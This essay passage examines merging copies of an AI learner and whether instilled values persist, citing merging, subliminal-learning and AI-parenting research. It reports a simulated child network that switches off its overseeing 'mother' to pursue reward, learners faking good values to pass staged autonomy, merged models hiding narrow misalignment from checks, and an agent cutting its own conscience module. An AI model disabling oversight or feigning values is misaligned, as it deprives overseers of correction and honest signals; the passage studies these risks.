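Those 72 models had all learned the same task. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) combined models that had learned different tasks, such as reading traffic signs and recognising types of car. The researchers called the change in a model's weights during fine-tuning a task vector. When they added two task vectors to the original model, it kept an average of 98.9% of the two fine-tuned models' accuracy. When they added all eight, it kept 91.2%. This worked partly because the vectors were nearly at right angles to each other, so adding one hardly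 affected performance on the other tasks. The researchers also tested different strengths for the combined change to choose one, a practical compromise between averaging the vectors and adding them in full.

Subtracting a task vector can also reduce unwanted behavior. Ilharco and colleagues trained the language model GPT-2 on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting change from the original model. The toxic share of the model's output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. In principle, developers could make a learner more honest by training a copy to lie, then subtracting what the copy learned from the original.

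*Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) tested whether task arithmetic works because fine-tuned networks behave almost like the toy model. Networks simplified to be exactly linear in their weights were significantly less accurate after merging, so task arithmetic also depends on nonlinear behavior that the toy model leaves out.

Other methods deal with changes that conflict. TIES discards the small changes in each copy, takes a weighted vote on whether each remaining weight should go up or down, and averages only the changes in the winning direction. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate. Voting is a reasonable way to filter out noise, but it could also discard what a copy has learned from experience. If one copy in ten has learned to distrust a caregiver because it caught him stealing, the other nine may outvote it.

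### How long can the copies stay apart?

Better-trained copies often don't merge into a better model, as Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) found in *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*. They fine-tuned image models on eight tasks for 2 to 2,048 steps. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the fine-tuned models' average accuracy rose from 88.4% to 90.0%, but the models made by merging them with task arithmetic, TIES or DARE became about 3 percentage points less accurate. Language models showed the same pattern. Longer training didn't harm plain averaging, but that method generally gave worse results than the others.

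The extra training steps went mostly into memorising a few difficult, unusual examples. Memorising them caused changes specific to one copy, and merging tended to erase those changes. The hardest 30% of examples made up more than half of those that the specialists got right and the merged model got wrong. Leaving the difficult examples out of training made the merges worse.

If a learner's memories behave in the same way, a merge would keep what was ordinary about each childhood and lose what was unusual. A learner merged from ten copies would still know that people say sorry, but it might lose the memory of the afternoon when one copy's caregiver cried after wrongly accusing that copy of moving money.

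Byrnes's copies, which separate for only an hour, are therefore much more likely to merge well than copies raised separately for years. Developers could also merge the copies repeatedly so that they never diverge far. Federated learning already works roughly this way. Many devices each train a copy of a model for a short time, and a central computer combines the changes.

Learning from reward may create further difficulties for merging. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) examined three agents that reinforcement learning had turned into specialists in coding, using tools and remembering long texts. All three began as the same model, but existing merging methods were poorly suited to the changes in their weights. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that earlier work studied agents from different research groups and found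 that training had changed few weights, in different places in each agent. When it trained agents with a single recipe, many weights changed, and they were the same ones in each agent. It attributes this to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on to the network and leaving the original weights alone. So how well two copies merge may depend on how they learned as well as what they learned.

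Merging would be harder still if developers had raised learners of different designs to protect against a flaw in any one design. *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) managed to blend language models of different sizes from the same family, mostly by adding a little of one to the other. Whether this helped depended on the pair, which model was added to which, and the task.

Apart from Frankle and colleagues' experiments and the blends of different-sized models, these results come from models that shared their main training and were then trained separately for a short time. The same is true of the experiments on misalignment and hidden traits described below. Twenty years of separate experience would be more like the main training than like fine-tuning, and would probably change the weights much more than fine-tuning does. The good results from soups and task vectors therefore support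 merging copies after an hour or perhaps a week apart, but they are weak evidence that ten copies could be merged after separate childhoods.

### What happens to good and bad dispositions?

Whether a merged learner would be honest matters more here than its accuracy on traffic signs. In 2024 Hasan Hammoud and co-authors found that common merging methods pass on misalignment along with expertise, so merging one misaligned model with safer ones can produce a misaligned model. They got better results by generating examples of safe behaviour and treating safety as one of the skills the merge had to preserve.

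Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, come close to testing the toy model directly. They used language models that became misaligned even on unrelated subjects after LoRA fine-tuning on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They merged two of these models with each other, and also merged misaligned models with harmless ones, after scaling the two weight changes to the same size. The table gives the share of the broad misalignment that remained after merging in Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on bad medical advice.

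| Partner's share of the mix | Toy model, harmless partner | Measured, harmless partner | Measured, misaligned partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 78% | 89% |
| 25% | 75% | 51% | 84% |
| 40% | 60% | 10% | 96% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 95% |

The toy model predicts that shared dispositions survive merging whole, which is roughly correct, but it badly overestimates how much of an unshared disposition survives. It predicts that half of the misalignment would remain in an equal mix with a harmless partner, and almost none did. Results were similar for a second language model, Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou and Rodolà merged only two models at a time, but if the pattern holds for ten, a disposition found in only one copy would disappear instead of shrinking to a tenth.

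This seems to contradict Hammoud's finding, since here merging with a harmless model fixed a bad one. Both results make sense if merging weakens whatever the models don't share, whether it is good or bad. In a merge of safe models with an unsafe one, the trait they don't share may be the habit of refusing harmful requests. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) offers some support for this. It blended models trained to follow instructions with their versions from before that training. Safety scores on a test of toxic language fell, but scores on a test of hazardous knowledge, which both versions had, hardly changed, and one model's score on that test stayed between 60% and 62% at every blend.

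Merging ten honest learners would therefore probably produce an honest learner, if the ten are close enough to merge. Merging might also remove a fault that only one learner picked up by accident, but not a flaw in the innate drives that all ten share.

A merge can also hide a fault without removing it. When a harmless partner made up 40% of the mix, the bad-medical model kept 10% of its broad misalignment but 37% of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four models and seven blends, broad misalignment usually survived significantly less than the narrow kind, and never significantly more. Zhou and Rodolà warn that a merged model might pass a check for general misalignment and still do the narrow harm. If the copy in the shipping office has become generally dishonest and developers merge it with an honest one, the merged copy might seem trustworthy in every ordinary conversation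 and still tell customers that a lost parcel is on its way.

Merging may also fail to produce dispositions that need several kinds of experience in one life. Zhou and Rodolà studied models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. One had trained on classifying that activity, another on answering open questions about it, and a third on both. They then asked each to find a secret word the other model was hiding, a task none had trained on. The model with both kinds of training succeeded 23.7% of the time. The other two succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of those two succeeded between 6.2% and 12.6% of the time.

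One copy might learn honesty from a strict accountant while another learns tenderness from a nurse. The merged learner might have some of both and still not know how to tell a patient bad news, because neither copy ever had to be honest and tender at once. A single learner that spent time with both people would have had the chance to learn how to combine them.

Developers can try to protect good dispositions during a merge. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues blended the change that makes a model safer into specialist models, which became safer and remained useful. *SafeMERGE* blends in layers from a safe model only where the specialist has departed from safe behaviour. Both methods need a trusted model as a source of good behaviour. For separately raised copies, the obvious candidate is the learner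 they were copied from, if its developers had good reason to trust it at that point.

### Teaching one copy what another has learned

Instead of combining weights, developers could record the ten conversations and play them to one learner, which would take 36 seconds at a thousandfold speedup. Because the learner would take the lessons one after another, a lesson common to all ten, such as apologising, wouldn't be added up ten times. Developers also wouldn't need to match up units between copies. After only an hour apart, the copies would still behave so much alike that the caregivers' reactions would mostly suit the learner watching. After several years apart, the reactions would no longer suit it, and the recordings would have the same disadvantages as any other recording of somebody else's childhood.

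A copy could also write training material for the others. Developers often train one language model on another's answers, a method known as distillation, and this can pass on more than they intend. In 2025 Alex Cloud and co-authors described an effect they called subliminal learning. As *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts, they instructed a model to be obsessed with, for example, cats, and had it continue number sequences. They then trained another model on the numbers alone, and sometimes that model favored cats too. Cloud and co-authors found that misalignment could pass between models in the same way, even after they removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally did not occur when the two models came from different starting points.

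The copies of a learner all have the same starting point, and a little mathematics suggests why that matters. Suppose a teacher's weights have moved by a small amount d since the fork, and a student still at the fork trains to match the teacher's outputs on some material. Let J be the matrix that describes how those outputs respond to small changes in the weights, and η the size of the training step. The student's weights then move by ηJᵀJd, and multiplying this by d shows whether the student has moved towards the teacher:

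d · (ηJᵀJd) = η|Jd|²

A square can't be negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or not at all, whatever the material is about. The calculation holds only for small changes. It doesn't apply to models with different starting points, because d doesn't describe the difference between them.

Subliminal learning may be less dangerous than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA. If that is right, the effect might not occur in a learner that changes all of its weights. But the paper studied open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, and Cloud and co-authors found the effect most reliably in OpenAI's models. Until this is clearer, developers would be unwise to let a suspect copy write training material for the other copies, even arithmetic exercises.

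It is safer for the copies to share written notes of what they have learned, since people can read the notes first. But the notes, like the caregiver's letter after a rollback, would pass on knowledge without the habits that went with it. In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) imagine a more powerful version, in which minds copy memories and skills from one another without taking on the desires that came with them. They leave open how far this is possible. It might be very hard in a brain-like learner, which would probably store memories and dispositions in the same weights.

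### Promises, secrets and loyalties

Sotala and Valpola's paper is speculative and mostly about human minds that join through artificial connections or as software. But many of the difficulties they list would also affect an artificial learner with ten different sets of relationships.

Two minds may agree in general and disagree in detail. In one example, two minds merge to promote communism and then discover that one favours Leninism and the other Maoism. Two copies of a learner might both value honesty, but the one in the hospital thinks honesty sometimes allows a doctor to delay bad news, while the one in the accounts office allows no exceptions. If they talked it over, one might persuade the other. Averaging their weights would skip this discussion, and the merged learner might end up with a compromise that neither had considered.

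A more immediate problem is that merging can expose secrets. Suppose a nurse tells the hospital copy that she has started drinking again, and the developers later merge it with the copy that helps the personnel department decide whom to dismiss. She confided in a copy that had no connection with her employer's decisions, and now the learner that helps make them knows about her drinking. Sotala and Valpola point out that a mind might refuse to merge in order to protect other people's secrets, even if it had none of its own.

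They also ask whether a merged mind is bound by contracts that the earlier minds made. It may be unable to keep all their promises. One copy might have promised a clerk never to reveal who reported a fraud, while another promised the clerk's manager to tell him everything it knew about the case. Both copies could keep their word while they were separate. The merged learner would have to break one promise, unless the merge had erased its memory of making it, and that would not reassure the clerk. Before a merge, developers could ask every copy to list its promises and the secrets people had trusted it with, and settle any conflicts with the people concerned, though some copies might have to stay separate.

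Merging could weaken loyalty to any one person. If ten copies grew up after a late fork, each devoted to a different caregiver, merging them might preserve their shared tendency to care about whoever looks after them but weaken each copy's devotion to its own caregiver. This could be a safeguard against a learner like Andro, the digient in Chiang's story whose copies would work only for his owner. But each caregiver would meet a learner that remembered less of their years together and cared less about her than the one she raised. If its good behaviour depended on wanting her approval in particular, it might also behave less well. This is a guess from experiments on bad medical advice, and nobody has merged anything with an attachment to a person.

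Frequent merging might be a relief for Maria, the caregiver whose learner had 10,000 copies. If the copies merged every night, she would have only one learner to keep up with. She could spend an hour with one copy and her advice could reach all the others, if the developers found a way to keep one copy's lesson from fading when it was merged with 9,999 others. But copies with very different jobs might soon become hard to combine, as Hanson argued about brain emulations. The learner she met each morning would also have 10,000 days of new experience since she last saw it.

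Sotala and Valpola also ask whether two minds that merge completely have died to create a new one, and whether forcing them to merge would be murder. As with deletion, much less is at stake for copies that have been apart for an hour than for ten copies that have each had their own childhood. Developers could avoid the problem by merging duplicates and letting the originals carry on. Sotala and Valpola consider this too, but note that if a mind refuses to merge out of a strong sense of self-preservation, its duplicate will probably refuse for the same reason.

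## Would the learner keep its values after outgrowing its caregivers?

A brain-like learner would keep learning after it left its caregivers, whether developers merged its copies or kept them apart. Suppose it leaves at twenty, in its own time, and readily admits its mistakes. It then spends ten years in a shipping office where nobody else admits theirs. By then it may know far more than the people who raised it, and it may have decided that they were naive. Parents can't be sure that their children will keep their values either, but studies that followed children into adulthood give some idea of what lasts.

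### How people make values their own

The psychoanalyst Erik Erikson thought that the main task of adolescence was to form an identity, a settled sense of who one is and what one stands for. James Marcia measured this by asking whether a person has explored alternatives and whether they have committed to one. *Identity processes and distress* defines the four "statuses" that result. Four young women whose parents all taught them to be honest could each have a different status. One has stayed honest without ever considering the alternative (foreclosure). Another has seen friends do well by lying, thought hard about it and decided to stay honest (achievement). A third is still making up her mind (moratorium), and the fourth hasn't thought about it and doesn't care (diffusion).

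People in achievement tend to cope best and people in diffusion worst. Foreclosure also has strengths, because even an unexamined commitment gives people something to rely on. *Identity Statuses throughout Adolescence and Emerging Adulthood* (Verschueren, Rassart and colleagues, 2017) found all four statuses among 7,906 Flemish people aged 14 to 30, including two kinds of diffusion, one carefree and one troubled.

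Unexamined commitments can last a long time. *Change Within Stability* assessed 105 people four times between ages 25 and 39. Fifteen had unexamined commitments (foreclosure) every time, and twenty-two had examined ones (achievement) every time. After 29, people moved between the two less often than chance would predict. The habit of examining one's commitments seems to start earlier. In *Daily Identity Dynamics in Adolescence Shaping Identity in Emerging Adulthood*, an eleven-year study, adolescents who explored more deeply were less likely to reach adulthood with unexamined commitments rather than examined ones (odds ratio 0.56).

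A learner could therefore keep its caregivers' values for years without having thought about them. But these studies measure how people hold their commitments, so a bigot who has never questioned his parents' views is in foreclosure just as the honest woman is.

### What fades after leaving home

Twin studies show more directly when a family's influence weakens. *Genetic and environmental transmission of political attitudes over a life time* (Hatemi, Funk and colleagues, 2009) combined data on twins followed through childhood and adolescence with data on adult twins. Between ages 9 and 17, the family environment explained a growing share of the differences in political attitudes, and genes explained none. In the early twenties, genes had a sizeable influence on the attitudes of those who had left their parents' home, and that influence stayed stable for the rest of adult life.

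One explanation is that adults choose their own surroundings. A young woman with conservative leanings from a left-wing family can, once she leaves home, choose newspapers and friends that reinforce those leanings.

Later studies make the pattern less clear. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* examined 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over thirty. Parents still had a non-genetic influence on most of the seven attitudes measured. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* compared German twins aged about 15, 21 and 27 and tested the prediction that genes would matter more in the older groups. It found no measurable increase, though it could have missed a modest one because it had only a few hundred families in each age group. For authoritarian attitudes, the influence that twins shared with each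 other but not with their other siblings did grow, perhaps because they talked about politics more with each other and with friends of their own age.

Whether people appear to keep the religious values they grew up with depends on what researchers measure. Discover's *Heritability of religiosity* quotes a study in which twins, aged 33 on average, rated how religious they were and how religious they had been when growing up. Family environment accounted for 56% of the differences in religiousness in adolescence and 18% in adulthood, although the adolescent figure relies on the twins' memories.

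People are much more likely to keep their religion than to stay devout. Pew Research Center reports that 91% of adults under 55 worldwide still have the religion, or lack of one, in which they grew up, and the figure is 99% for Hindus and Muslims. In the United States, 56% of adults have kept their childhood religion and 35% have switched, according to Religion News Service's *Why do some people stay in their faith and others leave?* People with good religious experiences as children were more likely to stay, though someone who has left may remember those experiences as worse than they were. *Why Do Some Americans Leave Their Religion While Others Stay?* (Alper, Tevington and colleagues, 2025) found that most of those who leave do so by age 30.

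Pew Research Center (2025) found that at least 95% of adults in India, Israel, Nigeria and Thailand keep their childhood religion, while half of South Koreans have left theirs. A Thai Buddhist who leaves home still lives among Buddhists, who reinforce what her parents taught her. Much of what looks like the lasting effect of upbringing may therefore be the influence of the society around the adult. A learner in the shipping office would have no such society to reinforce its early values.

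None of these studies can detect the effect of a lesson that nearly every family teaches. If all parents taught their children not to bite people, family would explain none of the differences in adult biting, even if the lesson lasted for life.

### Why Byrnes expects childhood to fade

Byrnes starts from the premise that a brain-like AGI will keep learning and changing after its developers release it. Developers can choose its childhood, but it eventually has to act in a world they don't control. There it will try different ways of thinking and behaving and keep the ones that suit it. What suits it will depend on its innate drives and on that world, not on its childhood. So Byrnes suggests, as a starting point, that developers who want a learner to stay good for a long time should mostly ignore its childhood.

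A simple model shows how quickly this could happen. Suppose that each year of the learner's life closes a fraction k of the gap between what its caregivers taught it and what would suit it best. After t years, the share of the upbringing that remains is:

remaining share = (1 − k)^t

If k is 10%, about half the upbringing remains after seven years and an eighth after twenty. At a thousandfold speedup, twenty years pass in about a week of clock time. The fading might be slower than that, because the learner may need to deal with people to discover which behaviour suits it, and it wouldn't meet them a thousand times as often.

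The weakest premise is that only one way of living will suit the learner best. An accountant may prosper for forty years through either honesty or flattery, because each attracts clients who want it. If a learner's upbringing determines which clients it looks for, the effect of that upbringing could last indefinitely. The conservative young woman reinforces her leanings in the same way, though hers came partly from her genes.

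Byrnes himself calls the starting point oversimplified. People who grow up in very different cultures end up with systematically different ideas about what makes a good life. Perhaps each of them would settle into whichever culture suited them best if they had unlimited time and knew every culture well, but nobody has that much time or knowledge. Byrnes expects an AGI to take irreversible actions quickly, so in that respect it may have less time than a person. A learner that grew up believing all secrets are wrong might publish a hospital's patient records in its first week at work, and changing its mind a year later would do little to help the patients.

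The learner might also be able to edit itself, since code is easier to change than a brain. A teenager can't make their convictions permanent, but a learner at the same stage might be able to. Researchers call this value lock-in, where values can no longer change. It would make childhood matter a great deal, and it would preserve the caregivers' mistakes along with their lessons. A network's gradual loss of plasticity could have a similar but weaker effect without anyone intending it.

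Byrnes also cautions that an artificial childhood may be far outside human experience. The effects of an extreme childhood can last a long time, as they did for children raised in Romanian orphanages.

### Adolescence over a weekend

The seven years from thirteen to twenty would take about 61 hours at a thousandfold speedup. A caregiver who left at six on Friday evening would find an adult when she came in on Monday morning. Human parents see signs that a child is changing over several years, such as new friends and slammed doors, and have time to respond to each one.

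Developers could pause the learner after each month of its life, or every 44 minutes of clock time, so that its caregiver could talk to it for an hour. A seven-year adolescence would then include 84 conversations, which one person could hold in about two working weeks. One conversation a month is not much, however. If the learner kept up the rate of human contact in the 5,000-hour upbringing described earlier, its adolescence would include 1,750 hours with people and last about 75 days of clock time.

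Extra contact gives caregivers a chance to notice a change in the learner's values, but they also need a way to prevent or correct a bad one.

### Leaving out the urge to rebel

Yudkowsky thinks developers needn't worry about sullen teenage AIs, because nobody would deliberately program an AI with a teenager's resentment of low status. An AI that wanted to know where the limits were could ask. Byrnes would presumably edit out the instincts behind teenage rebellion, along with rage and the lust for power.

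The learner in the shipping office is adapting to its colleagues, not rebelling against anyone, and an obliging learner might adapt faster than a difficult one. So leaving out resentment, though it seems sensible, might not prevent this.

Removing too much of the drive could also keep the learner in foreclosure. Someone who examines her parents' values has to be willing to think those values might be wrong. A learner that can't question its caregivers may also be unable to question the manager who tells it to blame lost parcels on the customer. Curiosity might make it willing to question them without hostility, if developers can separate the willingness from the hostility. Even without the drive, a learner could pick up sullenness from novels.

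### Handing over control in stages

Parents mostly deal with adolescence by letting go gradually. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes a similar approach for AI, called "autonomy-supporting parenting". People would give the AI strong guidance at first, then gradually let it make more decisions, starting in limited areas. They would maintain the relationship through dialogue and negotiation, with the aim that the AI makes its values its own. In practice, developers would include the AI's preferences in its training rewards, negotiate its written principles with it and discuss updates with it beforehand.

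In *Raising AI*, the information scientist Chirag Shah (2026) proposes a similar plan, with stages he calls Conformity, Consultation and Collaboration. People set strict rules while the AI can do little, explain and negotiate as it becomes more capable, and treat it as a partner once it surpasses them in some areas. Shah thinks containment works on toddlers but stops working as they grow. He insists that he is borrowing a method from parents, not claiming that an AI is a child or is conscious.

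Mossakowski and Grass accept that giving up control is risky but argue that keeping it is riskier, because control has to succeed forever. A staged handover lets early failures happen while the AI can do little damage and people can still recover.

Granting freedom in stages works only if good conduct at one stage predicts good conduct at the next. A learner that only pretends to have good values would pass every stage. Before the last stage, it also knows that people can take its freedom away again, so they can't see how it behaves without that threat until they can no longer do so. Parents take the same risk with an eighteen-year-old, but the learner could run 10,000 copies of itself, so misjudging it could do more harm.

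Mossakowski and Grass offer only one practical example, a system of several AI agents called Cade, built on the language model Claude. Cade emailed them after they published an early version of their paper. It reported that it had at first needed approval for everything it did outside its own files. Over about three months, it negotiated permission to write to people and publish its own work, and its operator went from approving actions to checking results.

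Cade also keeps a log of "folds", occasions when Claude's trained habits overrode a position Cade had written down. The log listed six folds that Cade hadn't noticed at the time and one occasion when Cade noticed and held its position. Mossakowski and Grass call Cade an initial proof of concept, but they aren't sure that it has internalised any values. Cade is a single system and supplied most of the evidence about itself, though its operator confirmed the design. It also rebuilds its sense of itself from files at the start of each session, so a learner whose weights changed with experience might respond quite differently to a staged handover.

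### Fixing care in place

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it cares more about people than about itself even when it is much more intelligent than they are. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) argues that a machine would have to be a child before it could be a mother. He built a small simulated world in which a "mother" network teaches a "child" network to look after people, then leaves.

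The people in this world sometimes get thirsty and ask for water. The child can bring it, which earns a token of thanks worth 3 points, or carry on with a task of its own for a reward r. Balogh compares the child to someone playing a video game when another person asks for a drink. The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty c whenever the child ignores a request, but neglect still pays once:

r > 3 + c

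With a penalty of 100, the child ignores thirsty people once its own task is worth more than 103. A learner whose own projects keep growing in value will eventually accept any penalty, however large, to pursue them.

Balogh therefore uses a veto. The child learns to give each action an acceptability score from 0 to 1, based on how it will affect the other person. It then chooses the action it likes best among those that score at least 0.5. If none does, it can choose only from those with the highest score. A bigger reward can change which permitted action the child prefers, but it can't make a forbidden action available. The child's own reward isn't used to train the scores either.

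In the main test, Balogh trained five versions of the child in a world with two people and removed the mother once the scores were accurate enough. He then put the child among four people, with a new way of asking for water, and raised the reward for its own task from 2 to 60. The child never permitted itself an action it should have ruled out, and harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum.

This result directly addresses Byrnes's argument, because the child kept learning in a new world and its care didn't fade. But Balogh had to supply a list of what counts as harm and a correct model of what each action leads to. The whole world needs only 27 scores, and he offers no guarantee for worlds outside the family he defined. A brain-like learner would have to recognise harm in situations its developers never imagined, and it might be able to edit the veto. Hinton thinks a caring system wouldn't want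 to switch off its own care, but Balogh has no general result on that.

In some versions of Balogh's experiment, the child switched off its mother. During its upbringing, she ended its turn whenever it tried something harmful, so removing her let it continue with its task. Balogh calculated that the child is better off removing her unless the thanks for helping are worth at least 82% of the reward for its own task. When its own task was worth twice as much as the thanks, all five versions of the child trained this way frequently switched her off.

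### How could a caregiver tell conviction from obedience?

Good behaviour can outlast the values behind it for a while. Balogh also let a voice that always says "everything is fine" influence the scores. If the voice has weight f, the score for neglecting a request, which should be 0.2, drifts towards:

score = (1 − f) × 0.2 + f

This reaches the pass mark of a half when f is 3/8. With a weight of 0.35, the child's care lasted through all 1,500 updates. With weights of 0.40 and above, the child began to permit harmful actions within 27 updates, but its choices didn't become noticeably worse until 129 to 535 updates after that. During that delay, a caregiver who watched only its behaviour would have noticed nothing wrong. Balogh could read the scores directly, but nobody yet knows where to find their equivalent in a brain-like learner.

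Mossakowski and Grass quote the writer Alfie Kohn, who thinks children must work out ideas such as fairness for themselves, with help, to become moral and not merely obedient. That suggests testing the learner on a case its caregivers never discussed, preferably one where the right answer is awkward for them. If a caregiver claims the same taxi fare twice, an obedient learner may look for the answer she would like, but one that cares about honesty should tell her that she has claimed it twice. It should also be able to say when its rule doesn't apply, for example by agreeing to keep quiet about a surprise party. A learner that only pretended to care about honesty could pass these tests, but it would have to understand honesty very well.

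Cade's log shows how hard it is to decide which values are really a system's own. In the log, a fold counts as a failure because a trained habit overrode a considered position. But the habit may sometimes be the better guide. For example, if Cade had written down that it needn't apologise to rude people and then apologised to one, the apology would count as a failure.

Developers could also measure how long the effects of an upbringing last, using an experiment that parents couldn't run. They could raise two groups of learners differently, put copies of both in the same simulated office, and roughly estimate k from how quickly the groups become alike. They could also vary the office so that honesty helps the learner in one version and hurts it in another. Copies that stay honest only where it helps them are adapting to the office, even if they say they are acting on principle.

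### When is a change of mind an improvement?

Sarah and Angelina Grimké grew up in a slaveholding family in South Carolina, moved to Philadelphia as adults and became leading abolitionists. If a successful upbringing is one whose values the child keeps, theirs failed. Developers who made sure a learner never departed from its caregivers' values would also prevent changes like theirs.

One of Balogh's experiments suggests a way to tell good changes from bad ones. He gave the mother a faulty rule that was too cautious in one place and left out a harm in another, then compared three kinds of child. A child whose scores could no longer change kept both faults. A child that went on learning only from what happened to other people corrected both. A child that also learned from its own reward corrected the excessive caution, which had been reducing that reward, but in four runs out of five it took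 advantage of the harm the rule left out.

Caregivers could therefore ask what made the learner change its mind. If it now tells patients bad news more slowly because it has seen how they react, it has probably improved, but probably not if it has stopped admitting mistakes because admitting them loses it bonuses. The motive won't always be so clear. Cade reported that it had cut more than 500 lines from its "superego", the agent that acts as its conscience. It may have tidied up repetition or removed a scruple it found inconvenient.

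The test also depends on whose experience counts. Balogh's child could correct its mother because Balogh's list of harms covered everyone in the child's world. Slaveholders in Charleston would have written a list that left out most of what they did to the people they enslaved. A learner with that list fixed in place could not have learned better by watching what happened to the enslaved people.

Developers could let the learner question the list but require it to argue its case before it acts on a new conclusion. They would need to pause the learner while they considered its case. The Grimkés' parents would probably have rejected their daughters' case, so the people who raised the learner shouldn't be the only ones to hear its argument. The hearing should include the people whom the old values had harmed, if anyone can identify them.
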